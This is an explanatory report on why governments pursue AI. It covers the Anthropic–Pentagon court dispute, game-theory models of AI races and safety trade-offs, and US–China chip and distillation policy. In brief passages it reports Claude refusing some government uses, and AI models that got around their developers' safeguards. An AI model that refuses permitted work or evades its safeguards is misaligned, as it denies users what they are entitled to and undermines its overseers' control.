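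Both rulings can stand because Hegseth had used two laws. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that the case there concerned section 4713, which comes from a 2018 law on buying technology, while the California case concerned section 3252, which comes from the 2010 law. The rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. They do not let the president ban Claude across the government, or let Hegseth stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

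The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile than their results. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the appeals court saw an ordinary contract dispute. The courts also treated Claude's refusals differently. Lin discussed one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and attributed it to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version. These differences reflect a disagreement about how far judges should trust officials on an unpredictable technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

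On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

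By September, before the courts had finished, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Because it had other suppliers, it was willing to give up a model that Hegseth had praised. OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. For most military work, the Pentagon seems to have valued freedom in how it used a model more than access to a particular one, provided that the alternatives were good enough.

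The outcome might have been different if one company had been far ahead of its competitors. In April, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it despite the dispute. When one company has by far the best AI, a government that relies on it has to bargain with the company or coerce it. If several suppliers compete, the government avoids this dependence, but one company's refusal protects citizens only until another accepts the work.

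### Where the motives conflict

Political control slows AI developers and raises their costs. A Chinese chatbot company has to filter its training data and prove that its model refuses forbidden questions, as ASPI's study described, before it can earn money from the public. Facial-recognition firms seem to have avoided these problems. Firms with police contracts from areas with more unrest produced at least as much commercial software as those with police contracts from calmer areas, and firms without contracts were not visibly harmed. Censorship therefore burdens chatbots more than facial recognition.

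A government that can punish companies at will may also scare off investment. Beraja and colleagues mention Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who they say was detained for months after angering the Communist Party. But they suggest that a ruler who needs AI to stay in power has a reason to leave AI developers' property alone.

Such fear spread quickly in the American case. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but Lin's orders prevented most of the harm. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen in the meantime.

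Export limits imposed for military reasons directly reduce sales. Suppose a ban on chip sales delays a rival by six months, but the lost revenue delays the leading country's own companies by two. The leader's advantage grows by four months, so a government that cares mainly about military strength has gained, but one that cares mainly about prosperity has lost two months of progress. The American controls on chips for China involve this trade-off, although nobody knows the real numbers.

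Secrecy slows the adoption of AI, and Ding expects most of AI's economic gain to come from adoption. Anthropic spent 18 months in vetting before it received a top-secret clearance, and the military and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model again before they use it. Some of this delay is justified, because a flawed model in a weapons system could kill people. But secrecy also prevents hospitals and factories from copying the military's methods, and developers from learning about mistakes they could fix. Secret use therefore adds little to the shared experience that helps a lead grow in Sytsma's model.

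The motives conflict most when a government wants a lead for one purpose and wide use for another. Economic growth requires many users and competing companies, but military advantage often requires denying rivals the same technology, which shrinks the market.

| Motive | Does it depend on being ahead of rivals? | Main buyers | Effect on the other two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control at home | Hardly, though domestic chatbots must stay close to foreign ones | Police and security agencies; online platforms for censorship | Police contracts help firms develop products for shops and for export. Censorship and fear of punishment hold other firms back. |
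| Economic power | Not for growth itself, but for market power and leverage over other countries | Businesses and consumers | Private customers pay for most of the research that police and armies later use. Companies that are far ahead can bargain with their own government. |
| Military advantage | Often, though a nuclear deterrent can work without a lead | Defence ministries and their contractors | Contracts bring firms some revenue and official approval. Secrecy and export limits slow growth, and foreign threats help justify surveillance. |

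## How game theory models a race and its cost to safety

A government that wants a lead in AI has to decide how much safety to give up for it. Testing a model and fixing its faults take time, which a rival can use to catch up. The best choice depends partly on what the rival does, so researchers analyse it with game theory, the mathematics of such decisions. They look for equilibria, which are sets of choices where no player can do better by changing only its own, though the result can still be bad for every player.

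### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In a trust dilemma, which game theorists often call a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only because it fears the other will.

In the RAND study *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive both games from one small model. Each of two countries chooses either to keep a steady pace or to race, which means going faster and neglecting safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which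 is less than half. If either country races, the extra danger reduces both countries’ payoffs by *d*.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is 0.25 and *d* is 1. Each cell gives the first country's payoff, then its rival's.

| *d* = 1 | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Race | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If its rival holds back, a country gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Both countries therefore race and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the danger is greater, and *d* is 3.

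| *d* = 3 | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Race | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Racing against a restrained rival now has a payoff of 5 instead of 6, so neither country has a reason to break mutual restraint. But a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and the game is a trust dilemma.

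The difference depends on the temptation to race alone, *t* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 in both tables. If *t* is larger than *d*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if *t* is smaller, it is a trust dilemma. The same payoffs show how much trust a country needs. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it does better by holding back when

*p* > *t*/*d*.

A country has to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival when *d* is 3, but only more than 10% sure when *d* is 20. When *d* is 1, the probability would have to exceed 2, so no amount of trust is enough.

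Governments need different policies for a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint is unreliable because each side gains by breaking it. The two sides would have to change the payoffs, for example by penalizing racing or giving whoever comes second a larger share of the benefits. In a trust dilemma, they mainly need ways to verify that the other side is keeping the agreement. A government that mistakes a trust dilemma for a prisoner's dilemma may race for no good reason, while one that makes the opposite mistake may sign an agreement that its rival would gain by breaking.

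Katzke and Futerman hold that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a philosophy teacher agrees and works out when this is true. The game becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of disaster passes 10% if a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good, or 50% if it would be only as bad as winning is good.

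Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, replies that even an enormous danger will not stop a race that has already begun. The right-hand columns of the two tables show why. Against a rival that is racing, a country's payoff is exactly 2 higher if it races than if it holds back, whether *d* is 1 or 3, because it bears *d* either way. The argument holds for a country that is certain its rival will keep racing and whose own racing adds no danger. The first condition rules out the possibility that the rival would stop if it could trust the other side to stop. The second is doubtful, because two countries that both cut corners could well be more dangerous than one, and then a large enough catastrophe would deter the second country from joining in.

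Catalini and colleagues also describe the AI race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. They write a country's security as

*U* = own capability − *ψ* × rival's capability,

where *ψ* measures the rivalry. A country that slows down for safety while its rival continues always loses security on this formula. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe that both countries share, so it could never produce a trust dilemma. It produces a prisoner's dilemma by itself only if *ψ* is greater than 1. If *ψ* is 0.5 and both countries gain 10 units of capability, each is 5 units more secure, and neither has any reason to regret the race. The regret has to come from the danger of misaligned AI, which Catalini and colleagues discuss but leave out of this formula.

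### Racing to the precipice

In these games a country either races or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how much safety the racers would give up. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

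A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A rival's success is therefore as good for the team as its own when enmity is 0, and as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and winning at that level would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard therefore stays behind as long as

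*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place. It chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.4, its safety is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.7 instead, the laggard could overtake it with a safety just under 0.5. Winning this way would be worth about 0.5 to the laggard, whereas letting the leader win would be worth 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42.

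In this model, a larger lead and less enmity both make the race safer. A laggard that narrows the gap makes the race more dangerous, even if it never overtakes the leader. When the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader halves its safety to stay in front.

### How knowledge of a rival changes the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams may take greater risks when they know more about each other. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and enmity is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

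| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams can become less careful when they learn each other's capability. A team with the maximum capability of 2 takes full precautions if it knows only its own capability, because it is almost certainly ahead. If it and its single rival learn that they both have a capability of 2, the lead Δ is zero, so the formula Δ/*e* gives a safety of zero for both.

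Knowing each other's capabilities can also lower the risk. When capability matters less, ranging only from 0 to 0.5, and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 67% if two teams know each other's capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own. Knowledge helps here because a weak team that sees that it is clearly behind can stop taking risks.

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A parameter *m* sets how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead turns into victory. A country whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, and 88% of the time if *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to win them. Knowing the rival's capability increases the danger only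 in quite decisive races, above an *m* of about 6 in one of the paper's simulations.

They illustrate this with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about missiles without proving they had them, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, while it had 40 itself. Secrecy plainly made that race worse, but building too many missiles does not necessarily mean building them carelessly. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, its achievement was public and the Americans were close behind. They hurried and launched their own four months later.

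A small lead in early research does little to decide who wins, because nobody knows which approach will work. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing results on nuclear fission around 1940, and stopped when a bomb began to look achievable. AI has probably made a similar shift, as developers now have a fair idea of how much more compute will improve their systems. This makes a small lead more valuable and knowledge of a close rival more dangerous.

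Governments may still have reason to share some information with each other. Knowing how good a rival's AI is differs from knowing whether the rival is keeping a promise. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace, because neither can see whether the other has broken it. In Gan's own model, if every developer published all its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow down to the pace they would have agreed on together. Real companies publish late and keep their best work private, but the result shows that sharing the technology itself can remove the motive to race, while knowing how good a rival's AI is cannot.

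### A model of a pause on superintelligence

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory at maximum enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for a disaster much worse than even total defeat. Two of the paper's seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

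In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and four numbers describe the situation:

- the capability gap Δ between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage *W*, from 0 to 1, which is how much better it is to win safely than to see the rival win safely
- the cost *C* of losing control of a superintelligence, so that people can no longer correct or stop it
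- the uncertainty *σ* about what it takes to build one, which makes the result depend more on luck

A country that pauses has a safety of 1. A country that races has a safety of 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15% chance of disaster. If a country's own safety is *s* and its rival's is *r*, its expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*].

Four situations can result. The table gives the values of *C* that produce each one when *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1, first for equal rivals and then for a leader that is 0.2 ahead.

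| Situation | What the countries do | Equal rivals | Lead of 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preemption | Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what they expect | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Subversion happens because racing alone greatly raises the laggard's chance of winning. When the leader is ahead by 0.2, that chance is 12% if both countries pause and 38% if only the laggard races. The leader prefers to pause, since it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to cause the disaster itself. Promises and inspections would not solve this problem, because the laggard would have to expect a better outcome from losing, or fear the disaster more, before it preferred to pause.

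In safe harmony between equal rivals, a country pauses even if the other races. Tan's argument fails here because the country that pauses still has some chance of winning, and its safe victory would prevent the rival's risky one. Safe harmony between equals requires *C* to be almost nine times the value of winning. More uncertainty makes restraint easier, because a country that cuts corners is less sure to gain by it. When *σ* doubles to 0.2, mutual restraint between equals can hold once *C* passes 0.8 instead of 1.6.

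### Working through the payoffs

A simplified version of this model shows what *W* does. Suppose that the rivals are equal and that a country racing alone always wins. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 1, or a safe loss, worth 1 − *W*, so a mutual pause pays 1 − *W*/2. Racing alone pays 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Restraint can hold if the pause pays more, which happens when

*C* > *W*/0.3 − 1.

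If *W* is 1, a mutual pause pays 0.5 and the threshold for *C* is about 2.3. If *W* is 0.4, a mutual pause pays 0.8 and the threshold falls to about 0.33. The full payoffs for three cases are:

| | *W* = 1, *C* = 1 | *W* = 1, *C* = 4 | *W* = 0.4, *C* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Race alone | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | 0.53 |
| Pause while the rival races | −0.15 | −0.60 | 0.36 |
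| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Trust dilemma |

Governments can thus escape the prisoner's dilemma in the first column either by coming to fear a disaster more, which raises *C*, or by having less to lose from coming second, which lowers *W*. Most public argument about AI risk is about the first of these.

The 15% risk matters as much as either. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, which are weak evidence for an exact number. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. With *W* at 1, lowering the racing risk to 5% would raise the threshold for *C* from 2.3 to 9, and raising the risk to 30% would lower the threshold to about 0.7.

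### What each motive does to the winner's advantage

The winner's advantage, *W*, measures how much a government needs to be ahead of its rivals rather than just have AI that is good enough. If *W* is 0, a rival's safe victory is as good for a government as its own, so no government has a reason to take risks to come first.

Fear of military domination raises *W* more than anything else. A government that expects the winner to disarm it or dictate terms to it will put *W* close to 1. A nuclear deterrent that still works lowers *W*, because the loser can't be conquered. Doubts about the deterrent raise *W* again, even if no disarming strike is possible, because governments act on what they believe.

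Economic growth mostly lowers *W*. If the loser can buy the winner's AI cheaply or copy it within a few years, it still gets much of the benefit. A government that expects the lead to keep growing, or the winner to cut off its supply, will estimate a higher *W*. The leader can also lower *W* by sharing its discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because both sides lose if it ends.

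Control at home has little effect on *W* as long as each government monitors only its own people. But if a government expects a victorious rival to rule its country or impose a political system on it, losing also means being subjected to the rival's methods of repression, and each side may then fear the other's victory more than its own mistakes.

A government that is unsure can average these possibilities. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that losing would mean subjection, with *W* at 1, and an 80% chance that losing would only mean lower profits, with *W* at 0.25. Its average *W* is 0.4. If it raises its estimate of the chance of subjection to 60%, its average *W* rises to 0.7, and the threshold for *C* rises from 0.33 to 1.33. A single alarming statement from a rival could therefore turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma without any change in the technology.

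### How far the assumptions hold

Most of these models have two players and treat each as a single decision-maker. In practice, companies do most of the development, and they race against domestic competitors too. Gan models three companies in a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one company slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its competitors slow only a little, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that applied to all three would reduce it to 6%. These figures come from assumed inputs, but they suggest that a government can't make a race safe by restraining one leading company. Governments aren't single decision-makers either. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders can judge the same uncertain situation differently.

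The models also assume that both sides know the payoffs. Suppose that in the RAND model one government thinks *d* is 3 and the other thinks it is 1. The second government races whatever the first does. The first would prefer mutual restraint, but it races too because it can see that its rival will. So a race starts if one government doubts the danger, or if its rival merely suspects that it does. Roussel and colleagues argue that *C* is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes since 2023. Those are signs of concern, but none measures how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat.

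Whether restraint can hold also depends on what happens when both sides pause. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, somebody still builds superintelligence, but safely. In the LessWrong post, nobody builds it, so a country that pauses gives up its chance at the prize. At a 15% risk of disaster, restraint can then hold only if the disaster is 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 2.3 times in the model of Roussel and colleagues. An agreement to develop superintelligence carefully may therefore be easier to keep than one never to develop it, if anyone can tell the two apart while the work is going on.

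A single finish line is perhaps the least realistic assumption. If AI brings a series of smaller advantages, countries can respond to each other along the way. Abraham and colleagues also studied a version in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries benefit from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint can then survive even when the one-off game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that cheats faces a rival that races from then on. This works if both countries gain more from mutual restraint than from mutual racing in the meantime, and if AGI is probably still many rounds away. As AGI gets closer, the punishment matters less and the prize matters more, so an agreement may be weakest when it is most needed. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate along the way, such as misuse and proliferation,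 and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

A model that lets countries only race or pause leaves out the options in between, such as slowing down a little, spending more on safety, or pausing only the most dangerous work. But when safety research becomes more productive in Gan's model, companies race faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the gain, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster.

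Finally, leaders may have more to lose than the public if their country falls behind. A ruler who would lose power, and perhaps be killed, has a personal *W* of 1 even if most citizens have a *W* of 0.4. If *C* is 1 for everyone, the citizens are in a trust dilemma while their ruler is in a prisoner's dilemma. A reader of the LessWrong post added that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether a leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Tan proposes making whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the damage, which might work on a company but would be hard to enforce against a great power. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may weigh a disaster less heavily than democracies do, and in their model a democracy that faces such a rival lowers its own safety in response.

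## Whether the United States and China are in fact racing

The United States and China may be in a prisoner's dilemma, a trust dilemma or no race at all, depending on what each government wants and what it thinks the other wants. American leaders say openly that they are racing China, while Chinese leaders talk more about using AI throughout the economy and making their own chips. Neither government's actions have fully matched its statements.

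### Dominance in American policy

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret, with public money and under military command. The US government has announced nothing similar for AGI. It has left the work to private companies, tried to spare them regulation, and restricted China's access to chips.

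President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety as soon as he took office, and on 23 January 2025 he told officials to end the other Biden measures regulating advanced models. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the AI Action Plan of July 2025 as continuing this hands-off approach, on the theory that American companies would beat China if the government left them alone. In December 2025 Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2025, *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*). He again gave global dominance as the reason.

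Hegseth gave the armed forces similar instructions in January 2026, when he announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", according to the Kroc Institute, a peace-research centre at the University of Notre Dame. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which trades safety for speed, as the race models predict.

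US AI policy became more cautious in 2026, after a struggle. On 21 May Trump called off the signing of a new AI order at short notice, saying that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The Daily Caller News Foundation cites a Politico report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had passed on the industry's concerns. Twelve days after calling off the signing, Trump signed a revised version. It asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, but sharing is voluntary, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Klare attributes the change partly to models that had got around their developers' safeguards and partly to the hacking ability of Anthropic's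 Mythos.

The official American aim is still AI dominance. The White House's June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), uses that heading, and in September Trump proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Use and self-reliance in Chinese policy

The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, issued in 2017 by the State Council, China's cabinet, is the strongest evidence in China's own documents that its leaders want to be first in AI. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its targets for the size of the industry included more than 1 trillion yuan of business for core AI companies by 2030.

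Later Chinese documents focus more on using AI. In August 2025 the State Council launched "AI Plus", a programme to add AI to research, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The programme's target is for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Two months later, in its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for China to take the lead in industrial applications of AI and for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software. Asia Society's *China 5* lists technological self-reliance among the main themes of the national legislature's March 2026 meeting.

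Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Their conclusion fits these documents and Chan's testimony to Congress that Chinese policymakers think mainly about how to use AI. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder has said the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive talks about going beyond it. The Chinese government could also be pursuing aims that differ from those it publishes.

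The U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that "Beijing wants control of the full AI stack", meaning everything from chips to finished applications, according to *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on the same subject. Controlling its whole supply chain would protect a country from foreign pressure, but would not necessarily put it ahead of other countries.

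China's chip purchases are better evidence of whether it is racing than its leaders' published statements. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chips that Nvidia, the leading American maker, had designed for the Chinese market, even though these were better than most of what Chinese factories could produce in quantity. Leaders who expected superintelligence within a few years and were determined to have it first would have bought every chip they could get. China's leaders were willing to slow down their own developers for the sake of independence, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to build superintelligence first. They might instead have been preparing for a long contest in which dependence on American chips would be a weakness.

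### Chip controls and their reversals

In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that fell just below the limits, and a year later the administration tightened the limits. In April 2025 Trump stopped sales of the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. He allowed them again in July, and in August the government negotiated a 15% share of the revenue. In December he agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

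The United States allowed Nvidia to sell good chips to China in return for a quarter of the sale price. A government would not do this if it believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the rest. Nvidia's newest chips stayed banned, but Chinese companies rented them in data centres in Southeast Asia, which was legal because the chips never entered China.

The Commerce Department closed this loophole in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule, which is unusual. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that under the rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence for advanced American chips if it provides "significant" computing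 power to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

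The timing of the rule shows how divided Washington is. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the administration issued it on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's board reinstated him within two weeks. Trump told CNBC that he "felt very strongly that [Huang] should come back", according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Huang has since told Congress that Nvidia broke no trade laws.

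Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes two American camps. Anthropic and many China hawks want strict controls now, because they expect AI that builds its own successors to give the leader a decisive advantage. Huang and others expect nothing so sudden, and argue that controls only push China to make its own chips. Rhodium estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms could use, whether at home or by renting it abroad:

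| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell China access through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

However fast Chinese production grows, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But strict controls may also speed up that growth. If China expanded production quickly because of strict controls and slowly without them, the United States would have five times as much computing power as China in 2030 under either policy. The hawks' case is much stronger for the years before 2030, and they care most about the next few years. Rhodium expects a muddled policy somewhere between the two.

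China has responded mainly by spending on domestic chips, but it is also starting to use export controls of its own. By the end of October 2026 it had announced draft controls that might limit the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) sees a possible shift away from China's long support for such models.

American officials had come to see China's free models as a threat. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and described them as a deliberate, state-funded strategy to make other countries dependent. It compared them to Huawei's cheap telephone equipment, which Congress later paid carriers to remove. The committee also admitted that American companies chose the models because they were cheap and nearly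 as good as the best, and that the United States had no competitive alternative at the price.

### The distillation dispute

The accusation that China copies American models grew over about two years. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer interface, according to Just Security. OpenAI and Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in early 2026, and the White House made the accusation official in April.

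On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, since 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. CyberScoop reports that they also called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

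China had already responded in July, when American officials threatened sanctions after Moonshot released a strong model called Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) dismissed the claims of copying as baseless and "a double standard". The spokesperson argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be copies, that some lead the world, and that American companies distil from Chinese models too. In private talks that month, however, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026).

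There is good evidence that distillation happened on a large scale, because Anthropic could count the fraudulent accounts. The ministry's argument about timing is weak, since a developer can start collecting a model's outputs on the day of its release. But the agencies' word "core" also goes beyond the evidence, because a count of tokens doesn't measure how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them. Reuters quotes one American official who considers distillation the main reason for China's progress, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several.

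Distillation can keep a company close behind the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake one. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, doubts it will keep working as companies get better at detecting it. If the agencies are right about how central distillation is, the Chinese companies' strategy looks better suited to building good-enough AI than to being first. Each American advance would also speed up Chinese ones, so the United States would gain less from racing ahead than it expects.

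### Scharre's test of an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021), a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology at CNAS, uses a definition of an arms race that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this definition, two or more countries of roughly equal strength increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Military spending normally grows by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20% to 25%.

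Scharre found no AI arms race. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, or 0.7% of its budget. Companies invested much more, but mostly not in weapons. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at about 1% of the defence budget. He described an "adoption competition", in which the armed force that is better at changing how it works wins.

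For 2027, by contrast, Trump asked Congress for a defence budget of $1.5 trillion, 44% more than the year before, according to MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones*. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* says this would be the largest increase since the Korean War. More than $74 billion would go to drones and defences against them, three times the previous amount. ExecutiveGov cites a report that a new group for autonomous warfare would get nearly $55 billion. That is about 3.7% of the request, though it isn't comparable with Scharre's 0.7%, which covered only research and development. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports another $4.2 billion for military AI infrastructure, which had received nothing the year before.

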